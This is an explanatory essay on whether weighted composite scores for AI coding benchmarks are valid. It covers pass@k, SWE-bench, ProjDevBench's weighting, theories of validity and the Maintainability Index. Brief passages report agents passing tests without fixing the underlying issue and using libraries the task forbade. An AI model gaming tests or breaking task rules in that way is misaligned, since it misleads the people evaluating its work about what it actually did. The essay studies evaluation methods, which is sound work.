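# Composite scores for AI coding ability: what measurement theory says about their validity

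## What a composite coding score is and what makes a score valid

A composite score is one number that its designers compute from several measured quantities by a stated formula. University league tables and the Human Development Index work this way, and so do many benchmarks of AI programming. The designers of these benchmarks measure the share of software tests that an AI system's program passes, along with something else, such as the program's speed or the code's readability. They then give each measurement a weight, usually chosen by hand, and publish the total. Psychologists working on mental tests and government statisticians working on country rankings have long faced the problem of what such a total means and how to find out.

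### From a task to a pass rate

A benchmark is a shared set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. HumanEval, an early coding benchmark, has 164 hand-written Python problems. As *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes it, the model gets the opening line of a function and a short description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and the scorer runs the result against tests the model does not see. The answer counts as correct only if it passes all of them. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) defended this kind of scoring by arguing that human developers judge code in much the same way.

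The usual summary is the first-attempt pass rate, or pass@1: the chance that a single try passes, averaged over the problems. Since a model's output can change from one try to the next, the scorer may draw n tries per problem, count the c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k tries picked from the n all fail. For k = 1 the formula shrinks to c/n. The 2021 paper shows three problems on which one try by Codex-12B, an early OpenAI model, passed with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Its pass@1 over those three is about 0.36. Allow 100 tries on the hardest, though, and the model would solve it about 39% of the time, so even this plain score depends on a choice somebody made about attempts.

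SWE-bench moved the tasks from single functions to whole code repositories. Each task comes from a real bug report on the hosting site GitHub for which a developer's accepted fix included tests. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes a final check that the tests failed before the fix and passed after it. To succeed, a system must make the failing tests pass without breaking any that passed before, and *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that a partial fix earns no credit. The system here is an agent, a model that can open files, run commands and edit code through a harness (the software that supplies its tools, prompts and working environment), so the score reflects the model and harness together.

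Tests can accept wrong solutions or reject correct ones. In the plotting package seaborn, for example, a curve-fitting function mishandled missing values, but the tests covered only the case where both inputs had them, so a patch that fixed only that case could pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) cites earlier work in which agents passed the tests without fixing the issue on 5.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that software developers had screened for quality. Rejecting correct solutions looks more common. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using the benchmark. OpenAI audited the tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct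 solutions.

Even perfect tests would leave out some things that people want from code. In *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents built a contest scoreboard that re-sorted every team after each change, which was too slow for the time limit. A timed test can detect slow code, but other agents finished their code and never uploaded it to the shared repository, and some used programming libraries that the task forbade. A designer who cares about such failures has to measure them separately. *AgentLens* (2026) also reviews the record of what the agent did while working. Designers may then be tempted to add all these measurements into one score.

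### ProjDevBench, a composite with two parts

Lu and colleagues took their 20 tasks from a platform for teaching undergraduates; among them are a train ticket system and an interpreter for the language Scheme. The agent receives a specification, sometimes with part of the code, and must deliver a working project. An automatic judge compiles the project and runs it on test cases. The execution score is the weighted share of test cases that the project passes, from 0 to 100, so partial success earns something. The review score, also from 0 to 100, comes from scripts that look for breaches of explicit rules and from a language model that grades readability and subtler compliance. Then:

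final score = 0.8 × execution score + 0.2 × review score

An agent may submit more than once (the limit runs from 2 to 18, depending on the task), and the highest final score counts. Suppose an agent submits three times, with these invented results:

| Submission | Execution | Review | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 90 | 56 + 18 = 74 |
| 2 | 75 | 60 | 60 + 12 = 72 |
| 3 | 72 | 82 | 57.6 + 16.4 = 74 |

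The agent's result is 74. Submission 2 did best on the tests but had the lowest total. Submissions 1 and 3 tie because submission 3 scored 2 points higher on execution and 8 points lower on review. A point of execution moves the total by 0.8 and a point of review moves it by 0.2, so 4 points of review offset 1 point of execution. This ratio, called an exchange rate in the language of indices, is the same whether execution goes from 20 to 21 or from 98 to 99. It follows from the two coefficients, not from any property of software.

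The same thing happens in the published results. Google's Gemini CLI agent with Gemini 3 Pro scored 64.81 on execution and 83.80 on review, for a total of 68.61. Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 scored 63.76 on execution and 89.31 on review, for a total of 68.87. Claude Code therefore ranks higher even though it did worse on the tests. Newer models have overtaken these 2025 models, but the totals are calculated the same way for any pair of agents.

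Lu and colleagues added the review because tests cannot detect rule violations or cheating. Yet a system that passed every test on every task and got zero in review would score 80, which is higher than the 77.85 scored by the best real configuration, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5. The rule list for each of the 20 tasks also includes a grade for readability, so a program that doesn't cheat but is hard to read loses some of the 20 points meant to punish cheating.

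Keeping the best submission also affects what the score measures. The agent sees the judge's verdict, works on the errors and tries again, so the final score measures performance with feedback and a limited number of retries. A first-attempt pass rate measures performance without either, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

### Construct, validity, reliability

Execution and review are the components of the composite. A weight is the coefficient on a component, here 0.8 or 0.2, but a component's effect on the ranking also depends on how much the systems differ on it. Economists and statisticians usually call a composite an index. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD wrote with the European Commission's research centre, reserves composites for concepts, such as competitiveness, that have several dimensions and that no single indicator captures.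 It also calls for an underlying model to explain why the indicators belong together.

A construct is a property that a score is supposed to measure but that nobody can observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with a person's height, which anyone can measure with a tape. Coding ability is a construct, unlike the number of tests a program passes, which can be counted.

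Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use. This wording comes from the American Educational Research Association's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Bandalos (2018) adopts it in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*, while acknowledging that rival theories of validity remain and none is universally accepted. Under this definition, we can't say whether a benchmark is valid without specifying what its score is meant to measure and which decision it will inform.

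CodeBLEU, for example, is a composite score, a weighted sum of four measures of how closely generated code resembles a reference solution. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) reports using it to monitor whether training is going smoothly and never to choose between models. Resemblance to a reference may well be good enough for monitoring training, but it would be a poor basis for choosing between models, since two correct programs can look very different.

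Reliability is how far a score would stay the same if somebody repeated the measurement. Coding agents do worse here than their decimals suggest. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that pass@1 from a single run moved by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run one happened to pick. Papers often announce improvements of 2 or 3 points. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the same study calculated that detecting a true gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs, and a gain of 1 point about 36. (Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so half the gain needs four times the runs.)

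A composite's components contribute unequal amounts of this noise. AgentLens reports five runs of one configuration, with a mean of 67.28 on a 100-point quality index and a standard deviation of 0.94. The component for formal verification, which records whether the agent reached the required final state, accounted for 60.5% of the variance. If ProjDevBench scores vary as much, two single runs of the same system would typically differ by more than a point. Lu and colleagues ran each configuration once per task, and the gap between Claude Code and Gemini CLI above was 0.26 points, so the ranking of those two could easily be due to chance.

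A reliable score can still be invalid. For example, a faulty test that rejects a correct patch will reject it on every rerun, so the score will be stable even though it is wrong.

### Three claims people make with one number

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks. It treats each as a chain from a phenomenon to a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon. Of the benchmark papers, 53.4% offered some evidence that the chain is valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The sample stops at 2024 and covers only leading conferences, so it misses much of what companies publish. The chain is still useful for examining composites, because people attach at least three different claims to the same total score.

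The most modest is a summary claim: this system, in this harness, scored 68.87 on these 20 tasks by this formula. To support it, the designers need to show that the tests and the judge work as described and that a second run would give about the same score. Lu and colleagues provide part of this evidence. Their language-model judge matched human annotators on 85.2% of yes-or-no questions about rule violations, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 (agreement after discounting chance, where 1 is perfect). They lack repeated runs. *DeltaSelect* (2026) makes a roughly similar, limited claim. Its score is intended only for comparing two versions of an agent on a fixed set of tasks, and its designers warn against reading it as a general measure of software-engineering ability.

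A preference claim concerns what is worth having. Anyone who uses the ProjDevBench total to choose an agent accepts, knowingly or not, that 4 points of review are worth 1 point of execution. Evidence for that claim has to show which trade-offs the users of the code would accept and whether different users agree, which test results cannot show. The OECD handbook cites gross domestic product as an index with principled weights, since it weights goods and services by their relative prices, but readable code has no such price. Lu and colleagues justify their weights by saying that functional correctness should come first. This supports giving execution more than half the weight, but it does not favor 0.8 over 0.9, and with weights of 0.9 for execution and 0.1 for review, Gemini CLI would have finished ahead of Claude Code.

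The ability claim, which is the one headlines make, is that the higher-scoring system is better at programming, including on tasks nobody has tried yet. This claim needs much more evidence. The tasks have to represent the wider field of work, other measures of the same ability ought to agree, and the score should predict some outcome outside the benchmark, such as whether a project's maintainers accept the code. ProjDevBench provides little of this evidence, as one might expect of a first version. Its twenty tasks, mostly in C++, come from one teaching platform, and Lu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the results carry over to other languages. They also list system architecture design as something they evaluate, but neither component of the score measures it directly.

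Evidence can undermine one of these claims without undermining the others. OpenAI's second complaint about SWE-bench Verified was contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks and their solutions in training. A model that remembers the fix does pass the tests, so the summary claim still holds, but the score no longer supports the inference to ability. Poor reliability, in the form of a large spread between runs, weakens all three claims, but a small spread doesn't establish that 4 to 1 is the right ratio for weighting readability.

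Readers can compare one total more easily than six component scores, and someone who must pick one agent will weigh the agents' qualities against each other anyway, perhaps less consistently than a formula would. Many statisticians would still publish only the components of country indices, mainly because they consider the weights arbitrary. Bean and colleagues lean the same way. They advise designers to measure each part of a phenomenon separately, though they allow that a combination can help when no single measure is adequate. Publishing both the total and the components takes little extra work. Lu and colleagues did so, which lets anyone check their totals.

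### The order of the decisions

The OECD handbook sets out ten steps and warns that a choice at one step can affect the others. For a coding score, the decisions are roughly as follows.

1. Settle the construct, or decide that the score will only summarise or state a preference.
2. Choose the components, and check that each measures what its name suggests.
3. Put them on a common scale. A weight of 0.2 has no fixed meaning before this: if reviewers marked out of 10 and nobody rescaled the marks, a perfect review would add 2 points to the total instead of 20.
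4. Set the weights, then look at what they do to real results.
5. Choose how to combine the components. Adding lets a good review offset failed tests; multiplying, or a gate that sets the score to zero when a condition fails, limits or prevents that.
6. Vary the earlier choices within reason and see how far the ranking moves.
7. Compare the scores across many models, to learn whether the components rise and fall together as the construct implies.
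8. Compare them with outcomes outside the benchmark.

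## Decide what the score claims to measure

AI companies quote coding benchmarks whenever they release a model, but few of those benchmarks come with a statement of what they measure. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) covers the nine that appeared in the reports for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, the newest frontier models in October 2026. One author, with help from a language model, read the publications that introduced the benchmarks and looked for the construct each was meant to measure. The announcement of FrontierSWE had too little information to analyse. Of the other eight, only DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual had an explicit statement. The researchers inferred the construct for the remaining six from their tasks, and labelled that of SWE-bench Pro "software development capability".

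The measurements were narrower than the labels. Five of the eight benchmarks report only a task pass rate. FrontierCode adds a weighted score for things like test quality and respect for the project's conventions, and this score falls to zero if the code fails any blocking criterion. Berndt and colleagues don't conclude that any of these benchmarks is invalid. They didn't audit the designers' validation work, and since one person extracted the labels, another reader might have chosen different ones.

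The review by Bean and colleagues is older and much wider. From 46,114 conference papers, they kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected the final 445. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they measured, though roughly half of the definitions were contested. The reviewers found the claims consistent with the scope of the definition in 435 cases and inconsistent in only 18. So designers mostly make claims that fit their definitions, and the problems are more likely to be in the definitions themselves. These figures are somewhat uncertain, because two reviewers read the same paper in only 46 cases and their chance-corrected agreement was moderate, averaging 0.524. Only 5.7% of the benchmarks, about 25, concerned code generation.

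They found that 61.2% of the benchmarks described their target as something made of several parts. The designer of such a benchmark has to explain how the parts relate to the whole, and theories of validity differ on what a good explanation looks like.

### Four theories of validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* about traits such as anxiety, for which no outside measure is good enough to settle whether a test works. They proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the set of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. In their example, a test meant to measure proneness to anxiety correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and 0.55 with how badly the student thinks under painful electric shocks. It hardly correlates with social class or career aims, so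 it is fairly safe to reject the rival idea that the test measures academic ambition.

For coding ability, the network might include the predictions that a model with more of it should also do better in unfamiliar repositories, and that renaming the variables in a task should make no difference. Another prediction concerns training, and it draws on a distinction about coaching that Cronbach and Meehl borrow. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the test score, the test is still a valid measure of intellectual functioning, but if only the score improves, the test is a poor measure. The same check works for a model trained on tasks that resemble the benchmark.

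Cronbach and Meehl also point out that people who use a word differently can't share a validation. Suppose one team calls a model "good at coding" if its programs work, and another only if colleagues can still maintain those programs in two years. Evidence that convinces the first team may give the second no reason to accept the score. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists quantify validity with the kind of network Cronbach and Meehl proposed in 1955, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

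Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued in the 1980s that validity is a single judgment about whether the evidence justifies the inferences and actions that people base on a test's scores. That evidence includes the test's content, its correlations, the way people answer it and the consequences of using it. For a coding score, the consequences include what happens once developers start to optimise for it. If graders give style points for comments and agents respond by commenting every line, that effect is part of the validity evidence, particularly if it shows that the style component was rewarding the wrong thing.

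Michael Kane's approach is more like checking a legal argument. The designer writes down each inference between the observed performance and the final decision, then defends them one at a time. For a company that wants to buy the agent with the highest score, the chain would be:

1. Scoring: the tests and graders gave each piece of work the marks it deserved.
2. Generalisation: other runs, and other tasks of the same kind, would give about the same result.
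3. Extrapolation: agents that do well on these tasks also do well on the company's real work.
4. Decision: choosing by this score leads to better outcomes than choosing some other way.

The argument is only as strong as its weakest step. OpenAI found that many SWE-bench Verified tests reject correct solutions, which weakens the first step, and no amount of evidence about real-world relevance would fix that. Results also vary widely between runs of the same agent, which weakens the second step.

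In a 2004 paper, Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden rejected all this as too complicated. They argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets this definition because temperature exists and moves the mercury. On this view, the network of correlations is at most evidence for validity, and the consequences of using the test are a separate matter.

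The last two theories lead to different conclusions about a total like ProjDevBench's weighted sum of execution and review. Under Kane's approach, the total could be a good basis for choosing an agent if the buyer accepts the trade-off and the four steps hold. Under Borsboom's definition, someone would first have to name the single attribute that produces both the test results and the reviewer's marks. If there isn't one, the total measures nothing, even if it is useful. Kane's chain seems better for most people who build composites, because it allows scores that only express a preference. But anyone who labels a leaderboard "coding ability" is making a claim about an attribute, and that claim should meet Borsboom's two conditions.

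### What the score leaves out and what leaks in

Messick named two ways a score can miss its construct, and the names are useful whichever theory of validity one prefers. One is construct underrepresentation, where the score omits part of the construct. A benchmark that gives the agent a description and tests the resulting code provides evidence about implementation but, as Berndt and colleagues point out, doesn't establish that the agent can work out requirements, design an architecture, review someone else's code or maintain an existing system. Researchers have narrowed the construct in the same way for people. One study cited by Berndt and colleagues measured programmers' productivity as the share of acceptance checks their code passed after two hours of work.

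Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than what the test is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require answers in a fixed format, which a model can get wrong. An agent that finds the right fix but writes it in the wrong patch format gets no credit, and its score looks like a failure to program. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries.

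The designer has to define the construct before anyone can tell whether an error comes from measuring something irrelevant or from leaving out something relevant. In ProjDevBench, for example, some agents lost points because they never uploaded their finished code. If the construct is the ability to write correct programs, those lost points are irrelevant variance. But if it is the ability to deliver a finished project, a benchmark that ignored the upload would omit part of the construct.

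Cronbach and Meehl showed how to put rough bounds on how much of a score's variance is irrelevant to what it claims to measure. Suppose that designers define coding ability as independent of format-following, but their score correlates 0.40 across many models with a pure test of format-following. (The correlations here come from the 1955 paper's example of a creativity test, and their application to coding is invented.) Squaring gives 0.16, so at least 16% of the score's reliable variance is irrelevant. If the score also correlates 0.60 with a set of tasks that plainly require programming, about 36% of the variance is relevant. The share that reflects coding ability would then be between 36% and 84%. The lower figure is tentative because the score and the programming tasks might share an irrelevant influence, such as dependence on the same harness. The range is wide, but it is more informative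 than saying that the benchmark "is valid".

Designers can also look for irrelevant variance by splitting the results by task type, if they record the types. Berndt and colleagues examined the task records of seven benchmarks. Six included each task's repository name, four included the programming language and two included the difficulty.

### Three ways for components to relate to the whole

Take pass rates in Python, Java and Rust for a large group of models. It is natural to suppose that each model has some general programming ability, written η, and that this ability raises all three rates. The reflective model puts this as

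x_i = λ_i η + ε_i

where x_i is the pass rate in language i, λ_i (the loading) is the strength of the effect of ability on that rate, and ε_i is everything peculiar to that language, including chance. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* compares the model to a set of mediocre thermometers. Each is a little off, but they rise and fall together because the temperature moves them all.

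The model has consequences that can turn out false. If every quantity has a variance of 1 and the ε terms are independent, the correlation between two components is the product of their loadings:

corr(x_i, x_j) = λ_i λ_j

With invented loadings of 0.9 for Python, 0.8 for Java and 0.7 for Rust, the correlations are 0.72 between Python and Java, 0.63 between Python and Rust, and 0.56 between Java and Rust. All three must be positive because the loadings are positive.

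Cronbach's alpha, the usual statistic for internal consistency, summarises how far components move together:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the component variances / variance of the total)

Here k is the number of components. The variances of the three components add up to 3. The variance of their total is 3 plus twice the sum of the correlations, or 6.82, so alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 3/6.82) = 0.84. Dropping Rust leaves alpha at 0.84 and lowers the correlation of the total with η only slightly, from 0.919 to 0.917. Dropping Python, the best indicator, lowers alpha to 0.72 and the correlation to 0.85. In both cases the remaining languages still measure the same η, but less precisely.

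A second consequence is that any outside influence that affects the pass rates only through general ability must change them in proportion to their loadings. If a developer adds a lot of Rust code to the training data and the Rust pass rate jumps while the other two stay the same, something narrower than general ability has changed. *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor* develops a formal test of whether a single factor can be interpreted causally in this way.

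High correlations alone don't establish the model. Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, notes that components with no common cause can correlate highly by chance, and that low internal consistency may only mean the measures are badly designed. AI models' scores can also correlate because a bigger training run can raise many unrelated scores at once. A higher alpha isn't always better, either. Cronbach and Meehl warned that "high internal consistency may lower validity". A designer who replaced the Java and Rust tasks with two more sets of Python tasks would probably get a higher alpha and a worse measure of general programming.

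Good engineers often write programs that are correct, fast and readable, so a general craftsmanship could underlie correctness, speed and style. But programmers also trade these qualities against each other. For example, hand-tuned code can be very fast but nearly impossible to read. Under a reflective model, a negative correlation between speed and style would be evidence against the measure, although a buyer may find that trade-off the most interesting thing in the data.

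The formative model reverses the direction:

η = Σ γ_i x_i + ζ

Now the components produce the construct. For example, η might be how much a program is worth to the team that runs and maintains it. Each γ_i is the effect of one component on that worth, and ζ stands for unmeasured causes, such as security or documentation. The construct exists apart from the list of components, so the list can be incomplete, and the designer can be wrong about the effects.

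The plain composite has no such term:

C = Σ w_i x_i

The formula defines C, so it cannot miss any part of C. The weights w_i are chosen. ProjDevBench's final score has this form.

Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, sets out what follows from each choice. Applied to coding scores, the main differences are these:

| | Reflective | Formative | Plain composite |
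|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the components | Effects of η | Causes of η | Parts of C |
| Expected correlations | Positive, equal to λ_i λ_j | Any, including none | Any, including none |
| Cronbach's alpha | Relevant evidence | Not a test of validity | Not a test of validity |
| Dropping a component | Less precision, same construct | Omits a cause and may change the meaning | Makes a different score |

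Applying the reflective checks to the wrong kind of score can lead a designer to remove something the score should measure. Suppose that across many agents correctness and style correlate at 0.30, correctness and speed at −0.20, and speed and style at 0.05. Alpha for the three is 0.14, which is very low by the standards of psychology. Removing speed raises alpha to 0.46, but the score then omits one of the three things that users cared about. Kruasom calls the cumulative result of such steps construct drift, in which the label stays the same while the measure covers less and less.

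A total with a low alpha can still be reliable across reruns. If each of those three components has a rerun reliability of 0.9, with independent errors, the error variance in their sum is 0.3 out of a total variance of 3.3, so the sum has a rerun reliability of 0.91. Alpha underestimates this reliability because it treats everything the components don't share as error. For a total like this one, the designer should estimate reliability by rerunning the agents.

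Dropping a component can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the weights are 0.6 for correctness, 0.2 for speed and 0.2 for style. Agent A scores 80, 40 and 60, for a total of 68, and agent B scores 70, 90 and 60, for a total of 72. Without speed, and with the other weights scaled up to 0.75 and 0.25, agent A gets 75 and agent B gets 67.5. The two formulas reflect different preferences, so neither ranking is a better estimate of some underlying quantity.

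### The dispute over formative measurement

Edwards, a management researcher, thinks a designer cannot add up unlike components and still claim to have measured something real, though the formative model is attractive for coding scores because it seems to allow this. He compares a formative construct to a bad survey question that asks for one rating of an employee's task performance, dedication and helpfulness. Most researchers would split that question into three, since nobody can tell which of them a rating of 4 refers to. But if they then add the three answers together, the total is ambiguous in the same way.

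Edwards's second objection is that the formative equation has no error term for the individual components, so it treats each one as a perfect record of the quality it stands for. Coding measures are clearly imperfect. For example, ProjDevBench's language-model judge does not fully agree with its human annotators. A third objection is that a cause has to be distinct from its effect. If correctness is part of what "code quality" means, it makes little sense to say that correctness causes code quality.

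The effects also can't be estimated from the components alone. Three components have three variances and three correlations, and the model uses all six numbers just to describe the components, which leaves nothing from which to estimate the γ's or ζ. Researchers have to add at least two further measures that η affects, such as overall ratings from two maintainers if η is the worth of a program. The estimated effects then depend on which measures they picked. Speed would probably get a large coefficient if they used two measures of the cost of running the program, but it might get almost none if they used two measures of how long later changes took, even though the construct would have the same name in both studies.

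Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017), in *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, answer seven criticisms of this kind, including those about error and multiple dimensions. They say that critics often treat problems common to all indicators as specific to formative ones, and that some of the arguments are circular. Their main complaint is that critics confuse causal-formative models, in which the construct is separate from its indicators (as in the equation with ζ), with composite-formative models, in which the construct is just a weighted sum of the indicators. Bollen and Bauldry make the same distinction in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*. Causal indicators have to share a concept, but the parts of a composite do not, and their coefficients are only weights.

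In *Calling Models With Causal Indicators “Measurement Models” Implies More Than They Can Deliver*, Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom (2015) take a position somewhere between the two camps. They agree that psychologists use reflective models too automatically, but they object to calling models with causal indicators measurement models.

Most of this dispute is irrelevant to coding benchmarks. Both camps would call a total with hand-set weights a composite, because it has no ζ and nobody has estimated its coefficients from data. In that case, Edwards advises dropping the construct and looking at the components jointly. Bollen (2011), in *Evaluating Effect, Composite, and Causal Indicators in Structural Equation Models*, argues that validity is more relevant to causal indicators than to composite ones. That is fair if validity means accuracy about a hidden quantity. Under the broader definition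 in the *Standards*, though, a composite still needs support for the decisions people base on it.

The objection about the bad survey question still applies. A total of 68 might come from a correct but slow program or from a fast one that fails some tests, and readers can tell which only from the component scores.

A designer who wants to claim a general quality of code can follow Edwards's alternative, which takes more work. The designer measures each component several ways, for example correctness with independently written test suites and readability with several graders, and separately asks experienced maintainers to rate the code as a whole. The data then show how much each component contributes to the overall judgment, which may be nothing. Kruasom offers a quicker way to decide which kind of claim one is making, which is to state what should stay the same when somebody removes a component,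 replaces it or changes its weight. For the three programming languages, the answer is "the ability we are estimating". If no answer comes to mind, the score is a plain composite.

### Mashups, and what the *Standards* require

Many plain composites are what the economist Martin Ravallion called "mashup indices" in *Mashup Indices of Development*, a 2010 World Bank paper. Theory and established practice do little to constrain the make-up of such an index. Its producer chooses the components, often from whatever data are available, and the weights. Ravallion did not object to adding unlike things together. Total consumption does that too, but economists have a theory of why prices are suitable weights for it, while the producer of a mashup index has no such theory. Readers often can't see what trade-offs the index implies. Ravallion wanted producers to say what they were trying to measure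 and to make those trade-offs explicit.

Coding composites can easily become mashups of whatever data is available, and their weights are usually round numbers. They include style-checker warnings because those are easy to collect, but leave out the effort of changing the code a year later because that is hard to measure.

*The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* describes formative models as "measurement by fiat", meaning that an analyst or other authority decrees which criteria make up the construct. Its example of professional accreditation suggests when such a decree is acceptable. An engineering director can decide what counts as good code at one company, because the director answers for the results and the engineers know who set the rule. The designer of a public leaderboard has no such authority over readers, some of whom run trading systems while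 others write throwaway scripts. The designer therefore has to give reasons for the chosen definition or let readers set their own weights.

Under Standard 1.14 of the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, test developers who combine scores into a composite should give the basis and rationale for the combination. Anyone who invites readers to interpret subscores should also supply evidence for that interpretation, so publishing the components next to the total is good practice but isn't enough. Standard 1.13 applies to reflective claims. If an interpretation depends on how the parts of a test relate to each other, the developers should present evidence about that internal structure. According to Berndt and colleagues, the empirical standards of the computing society ACM's software engineering group similarly require a new benchmark to specify the quality it addresses,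 the metrics, the measurement procedure and the sample of tasks.

Standard 1.14 does not prescribe a method for choosing weights, so a brief rationale is enough to comply. ProjDevBench already gives one by putting functional correctness first. A fuller rationale for the same formula might read: "This total is for teams that want a working project and would give up 1 point of test results for 4 points of review. It is not an estimate of general programming ability." A reader who disagreed with this rationale would know exactly which claim to dispute.

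## Check each component before adding it in

After deciding what a composite score is for, a designer has to check that each component measures what its label suggests. Pass rates come from running the code. For a quality such as maintainability, few designers have the resources to watch people maintain the code, so they use a number from a tool. *MoTCoder* (2023), for example, presents a training method called Modular of Thought and compares the trained model with others by running a tool called Radon on the solutions that passed the tests. The trained model's code got a higher Maintainability Index, which the paper takes as a sign that the code is easier to understand and modify. That may be true, but the comparison is evidence for it only if the index tracks how easily people understand and modify code. Once the index is part of a weighted total, most readers will not know that the total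 relies on this assumption.

### The Maintainability Index

Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister, of the University of Idaho, introduced the index in 1992. *Longitudinal Evaluation of Open-Source Software Maintainability* (2020) calls it perhaps the best established metric of its kind, and Microsoft's Visual Studio still reports a version of it. The usual formula is

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln LOC

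where ln is the natural logarithm and a higher result is supposed to mean code that is easier to maintain. Each quantity is an average per module, for instance per function. LOC is the number of lines of code. G, the cyclomatic complexity, is the number of independent paths through the code: one for a function with no branches, plus one for each decision. V, the Halstead volume, depends on the operators (such as + or =) and operands (the variables and constants they act on). If a function contains N of these in all, and n different ones, then V = N log₂ n. NDepend, which sells a code analysis tool, works this out for a short leap-year function with N = 22 and n = 12, and gets a volume of about 79.

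Take a larger function with V = 1000, G = 10 and LOC = 50:

MI = 171 − 35.9 − 2.3 − 63.4 = 69.4

If a programmer then puts two statements on every line, the symbols and the paths stay the same, but LOC falls to 25 and the index rises by 16.2 × ln 2, or 11.2 points. Most people would find the resulting code harder to read. Doubling the complexity from 10 to 20 gives a tester twice as many paths to cover but lowers the index by only 2.3 points.

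Microsoft's version multiplies the index by 100/171 and sets negative results to zero. If ProjDevBench replaced its review score with this version and kept the weight of 0.2, joining the lines would add 6.6 points to the component and 1.3 to the total. An agent would need another 1.6 points on the tests to gain as much.

The constants come from a small set of old programs. Van Deursen explains in *Think Twice Before Using the “Maintainability Index”* (2014) that Oman and Hagemeister used Hewlett-Packard systems of 1,000 to 10,000 lines, written in C and Pascal in the late 1980s. Engineers rated the maintainability of each system from 1 to 100. Oman and Hagemeister then calculated 40 metrics and used regression to find the combination that best matched the ratings. According to Shape of Code's *Halstead/McCabe* (2025), they tried about 50 regression models on eight suites of programs. The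 model they preferred had four metrics, so they were fitting five constants to eight suites. With so many models and so few ratings, one was likely to fit well by luck.

The current formula may not be the best fit even to those programs. Welker (2001), in *The Software Maintainability Index Revisited*, prints an early version that used Halstead's effort metric with a coefficient of 3.42. Later versions replaced effort with Halstead's volume metric and a coefficient of 5.2, but kept the other constants, 171, 0.23 and 16.2. A fresh regression would normally have changed those too.

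In practice, the index mostly measures the number of lines. Shape of Code replaced V and G with estimates based on the number of lines alone, and the result was within 10% of the real index for 99.7% of 730,000 methods from 47 Java projects. For a 50-line function, the simplified formula gives about 66, compared with 69.4 above. So a designer who adds the index to a composite is mostly adding a penalty for long functions.

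Such a penalty could be reasonable if long functions are harder to maintain. A 2012 study took four versions of the same application, each built independently by a different company, and compared their maintainability with various metrics. According to *Benefits of Applying Software Design Patterns to Backend Rust Applications* (2026), the study found that the index predicted maintainability poorly and that simple size metrics did better. Four systems is a small sample, but the study gives no reason to prefer the complicated formula to a line count.

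Heitlager, Kuipers and Visser (2007), in *A Practical Model for Measuring Maintainability*, criticise the index after using it for four years at a software consultancy. They were proposing a rival model, but some of their objections are easy to check. One is that averaging can hide a very complex function. If a system has 99 functions with a complexity of 1 and one with a complexity of 101, the average is only 2, and the complex function lowers the system's score by just 0.23 points. Another is that programmers have no agreed definition of an operator or operand in a language like Java, so two tools can compute different volumes for the same code. This is still a problem for comparisons across languages. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) had to combine several libraries and extend one of them, because no single tool computed all four of its metrics in every language.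 A gap between an agent's Go and Python scores could therefore come from the tools.

Some versions of the formula also add a term for comments, 50 sin √(2.46 × COM), where COM is the percentage of comment lines. If a tenth of the lines are comments, and the angle is in radians, the term adds 24 points when COM is entered as 0.1 and subtracts 48 when it is entered as 10. Anyone putting this version into a composite should first check whether the tool enters COM as a fraction or a percentage.

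The cut-offs vary as well. The early papers put the boundaries between low, moderate and high maintainability at 65 and 85, while Microsoft put them at 10 and 20 on its rescaled version. Bugayenko's *Maintainability Index* quotes Microsoft's explanation that it wanted to be confident that any code it flagged had a problem. The function above is moderate by the early papers' cut-offs, but it scores 40.6 on Microsoft's scale, well above its cut-off for high.

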